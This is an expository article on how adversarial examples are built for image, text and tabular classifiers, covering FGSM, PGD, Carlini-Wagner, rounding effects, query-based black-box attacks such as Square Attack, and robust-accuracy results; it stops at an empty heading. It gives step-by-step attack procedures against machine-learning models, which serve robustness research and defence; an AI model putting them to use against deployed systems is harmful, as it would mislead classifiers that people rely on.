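# How adversarial examples are constructed for images, text and tabular data: discrete features, continuous features and spatial structure

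## Adversarial examples and two properties of input data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while the correct answer stays the same. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which describes barely visible changes to photographs that the image-recognition network AlexNet had classified correctly. In the printed examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The phenomenon is older than the term. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists demonstrations from 2004 against spam filters.

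Researchers have since built adversarial examples for text, credit applications, network traffic, speech and DNA sequences. The methods differ considerably between kinds of data, and much of the difference comes from two properties of the features. Features are the individual values that make up an input, such as a pixel's brightness, a word or the value in a table column. The first property is whether a feature can change by any small amount or only jump between separate values. The second is whether features have positions that make some of them neighbours.

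Random changes are a poor way to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits whose brightness ranged from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the resulting images, but the classifier still got 51% of the digits right. Perturbations of about 0.06 on the same scale, chosen using the model, reduced its accuracy to zero. Attackers therefore search for adversarial examples, and their methods depend on the set of possible inputs they search over.

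### The search problem

Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's task as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss and $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations.

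The loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. For a classifier, it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Because the loss rises gradually as this probability falls, an attacker can use it to tell whether a trial change brings the model closer to an error, long before the predicted label changes. The attacker couldn't tell this from the predicted label alone, which stays the same until it switches to a wrong one.

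The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each feature. If the slope for some pixel is 3, raising that pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Training computes these slopes with respect to the model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes them with respect to the input.

The set $S$ is usually defined by a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make under some measure of distance. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest $\delta$ that makes the model output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines both versions. Fixing the budget gives the worst damage a change of that size can do, and minimising the change gives the distance from an input to its nearest error. An attack is targeted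 if it aims at one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

The formula implicitly assumes that the alteration leaves the label $y$ correct. $y$ is the label of the *original* input, and the search counts a success whenever the model's answer differs from it. For a photograph, a small enough budget more or less guarantees that the label stays correct. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives a case where the assumption fails. If a loan applicant's status is changed from "employed" to "unemployed", a model that now rejects the application is probably right to, but the search would still record an adversarial example.

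How an attacker searches also depends on access. A white-box attacker can read the model's gradients, while a black-box attacker can see only its outputs. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 features, a white-box attacker can compute the gradient for every pixel with one forward and one backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker who estimates the gradient by slightly changing one pixel at a time needs 785 queries, or runs of the model on trial inputs, for a single step of the search. This method also requires the model to return probabilities. Some systems return only a label, which most of these small changes don't visibly affect.

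Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and call partial knowledge grey-box. To construct adversarial examples, though, an attacker mainly needs the gradient. A black-box attacker can use the gradient of a substitute model and hope that the resulting examples also fool the target model.

### Three measures of a small change

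Three distances dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set them out together:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any one feature, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of features changed. For the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), the three distances are 0.4, 0.5 and 2.

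The three distances can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Switching one pixel of the digit image from fully on to fully off gives a distance of 1 under all three. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.01 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.28, but an ℓ0 distance of 784. An ℓ∞ budget therefore favours faint changes to every pixel, while an ℓ0 budget favours drastic changes to a few. Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three perfectly matches human judgement of similarity, and they decline to say which is best.

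The search problem can also use other distances. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the budget with a general condition $d(x, x') \le \gamma$, where $x'$ is the altered input and $d$ is any measure of difference that suits the data. For genes, the paper sets $d$ to zero when two DNA sequences encode the same protein and to infinity otherwise. Image attacks are the special case in which $d$ is ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

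### Continuous, ordinal and categorical features

A feature is continuous if it can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so an attacker can always choose a smaller change. Voltage is an example.

Pixel values are discrete, but so finely spaced that they are nearly continuous. Digital images often store brightness in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, such an image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, or about 0.004. Attackers can mostly ignore these steps and round at the end, but some attacks work right at that limit. Carlini and Wagner made the network Inception v3 misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

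An ordinal feature has separate values in a definite order, such as the number of late payments on a loan. An attacker can change a 2 to a 3 or a 1, but not to 2.4. The slope of the loss still gives the attacker some information about whether to raise or lower the value, but the attacker can't tell from the slope alone whether the loss keeps rising over a whole step.

A categorical feature, such as type of employment or a word, takes separate values that have no order. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would suggest an order, so the standard remedy is one-hot encoding, which writes a category as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that category's position. With three types of employment, the second becomes (0, 1, 0).

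One-hot encoding turns a category into numbers without making it continuous. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, observe that a valid switch between categories changes exactly two positions, one from 1 to 0 and one from 0 to 1. They treat an encoding as invalid if it has two 1s, no 1, or values other than 0 and 1. A gradient calculation can use values such as (0.3, 0.7, 0), but they don't represent any category.

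Switching between any two categories also moves the input by the same ℓ2 distance. Going from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0), for example, is a distance of √2, or about 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) identifies this as a basic problem with using ℓ2 on tables, because a far smaller change to a numerical column can often produce the same error. If the numerical columns run from 0 to 1, switching one category is a larger change than moving a numerical column across its entire range. An attack limited to an ℓ2 distance of 1 cannot switch any category.

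Discrete features are either ordinal or categorical. Text consists entirely of discrete features. Models convert each word into an embedding, a vector of real numbers that can vary continuously, but a slightly shifted embedding usually does not match any word.

### Positions and neighbours

The other property, spatial structure, has two conditions. The features must have positions, so that some are next to others, and neighbouring features must tend to have similar values. Images meet both conditions because pixels lie on a grid and most have nearly the same brightness as the pixel beside them. Image models often exploit this structure. For example, convolutional networks, long the standard design, process small patches of adjacent pixels together and combine the results.

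A simple way to distinguish the kinds of data is to reorder the features of every input, original and altered, in the same way and see what is lost.

Rearranging the features of two images in the same way destroys the picture but leaves all three distances between them unchanged. Each distance is a maximum, a sum or a count over all features, and none of these depends on the order of the features. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, an article on measures of image quality, took a photograph and a copy with added noise, sorted the pixels of the original by brightness, and rearranged the pixels of the copy in the same way. The distance between the two stayed exactly the same, but the rearranged copy looked much noisier than the copy in its normal order, so the distance cannot be measuring what people see.

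An image with a larger pixel error can also look less altered. In another of Wang and Bovik's comparisons, sliding a portrait slightly to one side produced a mean squared error (the average of the squared pixel differences) of about 870, yet the portrait looked almost unchanged. Heavy compression produced an error of only 309 but left the portrait plainly damaged.

The similarity between neighbouring pixels is a property of the data, and it survives in the statistics of a large collection even when the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way. *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (Roux et al., 2007) showed that about a thousand images shuffled in the same unknown way were enough to work out roughly where about a thousand pixels had been, because pixels that were once neighbours still have similar brightness. Shuffling does destroy the arrangement in each single image, which a viewer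 or a convolutional network depends on.

Reordering the columns of a table loses no information, provided that the headings move too and the model trains on the new order. For example, a record can list age, income and debt in any order. Columns can depend on each other, as income and loan size do, but their positions do not affect that dependence.

Text falls between images and tabular data. Word order matters, because "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" contain the same words but give opposite verdicts. Adjacent words constrain each other through grammar and topic, but they don't resemble each other the way adjacent patches of sky in a photograph do, so text has no equivalent of slightly brightening a whole region.

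| | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is | a pixel's brightness | a word or character | a column |
| Type of feature | nearly continuous | categorical | continuous, ordinal and categorical, mixed |
| Features have positions | yes, on a grid | yes, in a line | no |
| Neighbours have similar values | yes | no | no neighbours |
| Effect of reordering every input alike | the picture is lost | the sentence is lost | nothing is lost |

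### What changes with the data

The data's place in this table affects how an attack searches for a changed input, how it measures whether the change is small, and which rules the changed input must meet to be valid.

When features are continuous, an attack can follow the gradient directly. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that applying the same methods to one-hot text produces invalid characters or word sequences. Kuleshov and colleagues instead try replacing one symbol at a time and keep the replacements that best serve the attack. Tables mix continuous and discrete features, and attacks borrowed from images tend to change mainly the continuous ones. In the benchmark *TabAttackBench* (2025), the widely used Adult dataset has 105 features after encoding, 99 of them categorical, and all but one of the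 gradient-style attacks mostly altered the numerical features.

A separate problem is that a numerically small change can greatly alter meaning. Zhang and colleagues note that deleting one negation reverses the sentiment of a sentence, yet by ℓ0 this is about as small as an edit can be. Changing the loan applicant's status to "unemployed" is just as small by that measure.

An image is valid as long as each pixel stays between 0 and 1, which an attacker can enforce one pixel at a time. Text needs real words in a plausible order. In a table, the rules can link columns. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt, so an attack that adds 500 euros to the credit-card debt must also add 500 to the total, regardless of the gradient for that column. An attacker cannot plausibly change some columns, such as blood group or date of birth.

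## Continuous features: many small changes along the gradient

When every feature can change by a small amount, an attacker can change all of them at once, and the effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain adversarial examples in 2014, starting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

### The largest change to a linear score

Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, together with a constant $b$:

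$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. For an image of class B, the attacker wants to push the score above zero. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Under an ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker can set each $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the other features do. The best choice is $+\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and $-\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. Each feature then contributes $\varepsilon |w_i|$, so

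$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_i w_i \delta_i \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 features. A common budget for it is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight brightness levels. If every weight has a size of 0.01, each feature moves the score by only 0.0003, but together they move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability for class A, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and a shift of 0.96 can raise that probability from 30% to 53%.

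Random noise is a poor attack because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. Changing every feature by 8/255 in a random direction would typically move the score by only about 0.017.

Suppose instead that the 3,072 features can only be 0 or 1. Flipping one feature changes the score by 0.01, so the same shift takes 97 flips that each raise the score. Flipping a feature with a positive weight raises the score only if the feature is currently 0, and flipping one with a negative weight does so only if it is currently 1. The 97 flips affect 3% of the features, but their ℓ2 distance is 9.8, compared with 1.7 for the continuous perturbation.

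### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. For small changes, though, the gradient of the loss can stand in for the weights:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$$

The argument for the linear score then gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

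The attacker computes one gradient, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, regardless of the gradient's magnitude at that pixel. This is the right choice under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far another can move. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$, and pixels with larger gradients move further.

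For logistic regression the method is exact, because the slopes of the loss always have either the same signs as the weights or the opposite signs, depending on the correct class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. That is a large budget, but the original digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones. At the same budget, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits from all ten classes.

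### Where the straight line bends

The linear approximation describes the loss near the original image, but a deep network's slopes change as the image moves away from it. Many networks consist of units whose output follows one straight line up to a bend and another after it. Such a network is exactly linear inside each of a huge number of small regions, with different slopes in each. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, with more bends in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

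I would not go quite that far, because a path can have many bends and still be nearly straight.

 

Carlini and Wagner measured the score of the wrong class along the path from an image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 digits and 1,000 CIFAR images. The score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, but their perturbations were much smaller than typical FGSM ones. Over longer distances, the first gradient becomes less reliable. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations align with it less and less as the budget grows, and that some even point partly against it.

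### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, does this in four stages:

1. **Start.** Pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. **Step.** Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
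3. **Project.** If the result breaks the budget, move it to the nearest point that doesn't, and keep every pixel between 0 and 1.
4. **Repeat** for a fixed number of steps, and if there is time, start again from another random point.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

A pixel with an original brightness of 0.500 can range from 0.469 to 0.531 under a budget of 8/255. If it starts at 0.520 and $\alpha$ is 2/255, the first step takes it to 0.528. The second would take it to 0.536, so the projection lowers it to 0.531. If the slope has changed sign by the third step, the pixel moves back down to 0.524, a correction that FGSM can't make.

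Projection is this easy because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker scales down the whole perturbation. If its length is 0.5 and the budget is 0.25, the attacker halves every entry, which keeps the direction the same.

PGD could still get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though the loss is much higher elsewhere. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

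### The smallest sufficient change

PGD works within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2016 instead looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. Since the predicted label gives a gradient search nothing to follow, they replaced the requirement that the model output $t$ with a quantity that falls gradually:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

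Here $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before conversion to a probability. The function $f$ measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. At that point only the first term matters, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original.

The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the search barely changes the image, and if it is too large, the search reaches the wrong label with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner choose $c$ by binary search, trying 20 values with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each.

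They also avoid projection by adjusting new variables $w_i$ and setting each pixel to $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$. The ℓ0 distance has no useful gradient, so for that distance they run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contribute least, until too few unfrozen pixels remain for the attack to succeed.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$, and the best gave perturbations about three times smaller than the worst, which was cross-entropy. When a network is very confident, the cross-entropy loss for a wrong label makes it hard to balance the two terms, so no single $c$ works well throughout the search. Their attack also showed that a weak search can make a defence look stronger than it is. Defensive distillation, a training method, had appeared to cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded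 against it every time.

One such search per image gives the success rate at any budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each. But the search takes many gradient computations, so *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) compared the attacks using only a few per image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, FGSM needed an average ℓ2 distance of 9.18 and failed on 12% of them. An ℓ2 version of PGD reached 1.85 with 100 steps, and Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 1.70 with the same number, far fewer than it normally uses. The paper's own method reached 0.28. It quickly crosses into the region where the model's answer is wrong, then moves along the border, at right angles to the gradient, so that the loss stays roughly constant while the distance shrinks.

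### When pixels stop being continuous

All these attacks treat brightness as a real number, so saving the result as an 8-bit image rounds the perturbation. A pixel that changed by less than half a level, about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, returns to its original value.

Rounding to whole colour levels doesn't affect FGSM with a budget of 8/255, since every pixel moves by exactly eight levels unless it reaches black or white first. More precise attacks make smaller changes, which rounding can remove. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, and an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 spread evenly over them changes each value by about a twentieth of a level. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues calculate that rounding is likely to erase a step with an ℓ2 distance below 0.1 entirely.

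At that scale, the search becomes discrete. If each altered value moves by one level, an ℓ2 distance of 0.28 corresponds to about 5,100 altered values, or 2% of the image. The attacker is then mostly choosing which values to change, much as with the 0/1 features.

An attack's discretization gap is the strength it loses in rounding. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 open-source attack tools and found larger losses than the slight one Carlini and Wagner had described. Rounding reduced the success rates of 14 tools, eight of them by more than 50 percentage points. The worst drops were from 100% to about 10%. Of the 14, only FGSM had settings that could avoid the problem entirely.

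Attackers have several ways to allow for rounding:

- **Repair the result.** Carlini and Wagner round at the end and, if the attack has stopped working, change one pixel value at a time until it works again. In their experiments this never failed.
- **Round at every step.** Later steps can then compensate for what rounding has undone. With 100 steps, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues' method needed an average distance of 1.43 when they rounded only at the end and 0.32 when they rounded after each step. Adjusting the step lengths for rounding as well gave the 0.28.
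- **Round in the useful direction.** Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, use the gradient to decide whether a fractional value goes up or down. A brightness of 120.3 becomes 121 if a brighter pixel raises the loss, although 120 is nearer.
- **Search whole levels from the start.** Bu and colleagues did this without gradients and succeeded on close to 100% of images.

So 256 levels are fine enough for gradients to guide the search, as long as the attacker checks the saved image. Much coarser levels are an obstacle. With only three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1, a change of 8/255 has no effect on a pixel unless its brightness is already close to 0.25 or 0.75. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports that a classifier with three-level images kept 80.08% accuracy under PGD, compared with 85.85% without an attack. Models whose internal steps leave no usable gradient pose a different problem.

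### How well current image classifiers hold up

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack makes it look too high, so researchers now mostly report it under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different losses, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one, Square, queries the model without using its gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

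Standard training gives almost no protection. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), an ordinary face classifier was 95.8% accurate on unaltered photographs and 0% accurate under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that PGD generates against it during training. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with PGD. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

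| Images | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, but a more recent comparison gives similar figures for ImageNet. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for the strongest of four adversarially trained models. Their results for PGD with 100 steps bear on Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. In all four models, accuracy was only 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so plain PGD already found most of the errors.

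Robust models are less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel finds an average drop of 8.5 percentage points for adversarially trained ImageNet models compared with standard models of the same architecture. Larger models and more training data raise accuracy on adversarial images in CIFAR-10, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which this accuracy levels off near 90%. Part of the remaining gap comes from altered images that also fool people, so their original labels are no longer clearly correct.

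## Spatial structure in images: neighbouring pixels changed together

Projected gradient descent treats an image as a list of numbers. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way and rewired the classifier to match, the attack would find the same perturbations in shuffled form. Attackers can also use the pixels' positions. A black-box attacker can test a group of neighbouring pixels with one query, which makes the search much shorter. An attacker can also measure a change by how far it moves the contents of an image, which allows alterations that an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget would rule out.

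### One slope per tile

Estimating a gradient one value at a time takes 785 queries for a digit image. A photograph sized for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 268,204 queries, according to *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018). Ten steps of projected gradient descent would take almost 2.7 million.

An attack often succeeds even with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues gave the fast gradient sign method the correct gradient sign for a random fifth of the image's values and random signs for the rest. One step with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 still made the classifier misclassify more than 60% of 1,000 photographs.

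Natural evolution strategies (NES), the leading method at the time, gets a rough gradient from random patterns. The attacker adds faint noise $u_k$ to the whole image, queries the model, does this $N$ times, and averages the patterns, weighting each by the loss it produced:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} L(x+\sigma u_k,\, y)\, u_k$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the loss get more weight, so the average points slightly towards the gradient. In these experiments NES used 100 queries per step, while the gradient has 268,203 entries. The best estimate from 100 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is still close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance.

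With images, the attacker knows that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and that the slopes of the loss at those pixels tend to be similar too. Ilyas and colleagues took the gradients for 5,000 photographs, divided them into square tiles and replaced all the slopes in each tile with their average. The averaged gradients still had a fairly high cosine similarity to the originals, even with large tiles.

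An attacker can therefore estimate one value per tile and colour channel. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,450. The best estimate from 100 random patterns then has a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with the tiled gradient, six times as high as without tiling.

The benefit of changing a tile's pixels together depends on neighbouring pixels having similar slopes. If all 36 slopes in a tile are equal, brightening the whole tile changes the loss 36 times as much as brightening one pixel. If their signs were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the change would typically be only six times as large. Sound and graphs also have neighbourhoods, but the method would be useless on a table, where a "tile" might average the slopes for age and debt, which need not be similar.

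Ilyas and colleagues built their attack on bandit optimization, a family of methods for problems in which each trial reveals only its own outcome. The attack keeps a running estimate $v$ of the gradient, with one value per tile and channel, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random pattern $u$ of the same size as $v$, and form two candidates, $v+\delta u$ and $v-\delta u$, where $\delta$ is a small number.
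2. Stretch both candidates to the size of the image, add a little of each to the current image, and query the model on the two results.
3. Move $v$ towards $u$ if the candidate containing $+\delta u$ gave the higher loss, and away from $u$ otherwise, by an amount that depends on the difference.
4. Move the image a short way in the direction of $v$, and project it back into the budget.

Each round uses two queries. The attack carries $v$ over from one round to the next because the gradient changes slowly as the image is altered. Along the path of an NES attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

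The researchers tested the two ideas on Inception v3 with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a limit of 10,000 queries per photograph. The query counts below cover only photographs on which NES succeeded, so that failures don't distort the comparison.

| Attack | Failure rate, ℓ∞ | Failure rate, ℓ2 | Average queries, ℓ∞ | Average queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 34.4% | 1,735 | 2,938 |
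| Reusing past gradients | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1,214 | 2,421 |
| Reusing past gradients, with tiles | 4.6% | 15.5% | 703 | 999 |

Under the ℓ2 budget, most of the improvement came from the tiles. Among the other networks tested, the full attack did worse than NES only on VGG16, an older convolutional network, where it failed on 17.2% of photographs under ℓ2, compared with 11.6% for NES. The attack's settings had been tuned on Inception v3 and were not changed for the other networks.

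### Square Attack

Tiles lie on a fixed grid, so the most important part of an image may straddle several of them. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) allows blocks to be placed anywhere. Instead of estimating gradients, it makes a random change and keeps it only if it helps.

They started from the observation that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually push almost every value to the edge of the budget, to either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. An attacker then only has to choose a sign for each value. Although pixels are nearly continuous, the search becomes a discrete one, and it goes like this:

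1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and colour channel, choose $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose the side length of a square from a fixed schedule, and place the square at random.
3. For each colour channel, choose a sign at random, and add $2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ to every pixel in the square.
4. Project the result back into the budget. A pixel at $-\varepsilon$ that gains $2\varepsilon$ ends at $+\varepsilon$, while one already at $+\varepsilon$ stays there.
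5. Query the model. Keep the square if it has reduced the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score.
6. Stop as soon as the model gives a wrong label. Otherwise return to step 2.

The squares start large and shrink. In the standard ℓ∞ setting, the first ones cover 5% of the image, and the schedule halves this share eight times over 10,000 queries. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the side length falls from 50 pixels to 3. Later squares refine the coarse changes from earlier ones, much as a gradient attack might reduce its step size.

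The argument for squares comes from convolutional networks. The first layer of such a network slides a small filter, say 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds the results. If an attacker changes some pixels by at most $\varepsilon$, the output at that position can change by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{\text{altered pixels under the filter}} |w_{ij}|$$

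This limit is highest when the attacker has altered every pixel under the filter. An attacker who can alter a fixed number of pixels does best to arrange them so that the filter fits entirely inside the altered region at as many positions as possible. In a rectangle of $a$ by $b$ pixels, an $s$ by $s$ filter fits at $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ positions. For 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square gives 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle gives 14, and a 3 by 12 rectangle gives 10. Scattered pixels usually give none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the shape closest to one, is always best.

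This argument only establishes a limit, though. Reaching it requires each change to have the same sign as the weight that multiplies it, whereas Square Attack gives a whole square the same sign in each channel. A simple edge detector, whose weights add up to zero, responds to such a square only at its border. A large change in the first layer also doesn't guarantee the wrong label the attacker wants.

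The experiments are more convincing. Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced parts of the attack one at a time and tested each version on 1,000 photographs against the convolutional network ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Every version eventually succeeded on every photograph the network had classified correctly, so the versions differ only in the number of queries they needed.

| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
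|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | separate for each pixel | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | separate for each pixel | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Changing the same number of pixels in a square rather than scattering them reduces the average from 339 queries to 73. Most of this reduction comes from keeping the pixels together, since rectangles already bring the average down to 93. Giving each square one sign per channel also reduces the average, from 153 to 73. The argument about filters doesn't explain this, but it fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that neighbouring slopes are similar, so if raising one pixel raises the loss, raising the pixels around it probably does too.

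The stripes are a separate technique, which Andriushchenko and colleagues chose because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such fine, regular patterns. On VGG-16, the median number of queries was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the photographs. On Inception v3, Square Attack needed 197 queries on average and failed on 0.3% of photographs, while the bandit attack needed 957 and failed on 3.4%.

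An ℓ2 budget makes this kind of search harder, because an attack that has used it up can change one place more only by changing another less. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack therefore picks two windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget to add a new pattern in the other. The pattern has two halves of opposite sign, each strongest at its centre, because ℓ2 perturbations tend to concentrate in a few places. This version failed on 7.1% of photographs against Inception v3 and took 1,100 queries on average.

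Square Attack can also succeed when a model's gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 2.5. A single run of Square Attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2.4%, while projected gradient descent left it at 36.0% even after 100 random restarts.

More recent work supports letting the blocks move freely. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) studies a search in which a group of trial perturbations drifts towards the best of them. Roith and colleagues ran it both on a fixed grid of tiles and with squares that could appear anywhere. On ResNet-50, the grid took 250 queries on average and the squares took 96, though the version with squares also used a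 smaller group, which may explain some of the difference. When they instead fixed the number of squares at 50 and searched over their positions and sizes, the attack failed on 9.5% of photographs, so using squares doesn't make up for a poor search. The original Square Attack, which has a much simpler rule, still beat all of these versions.

### Squares and vision transformers

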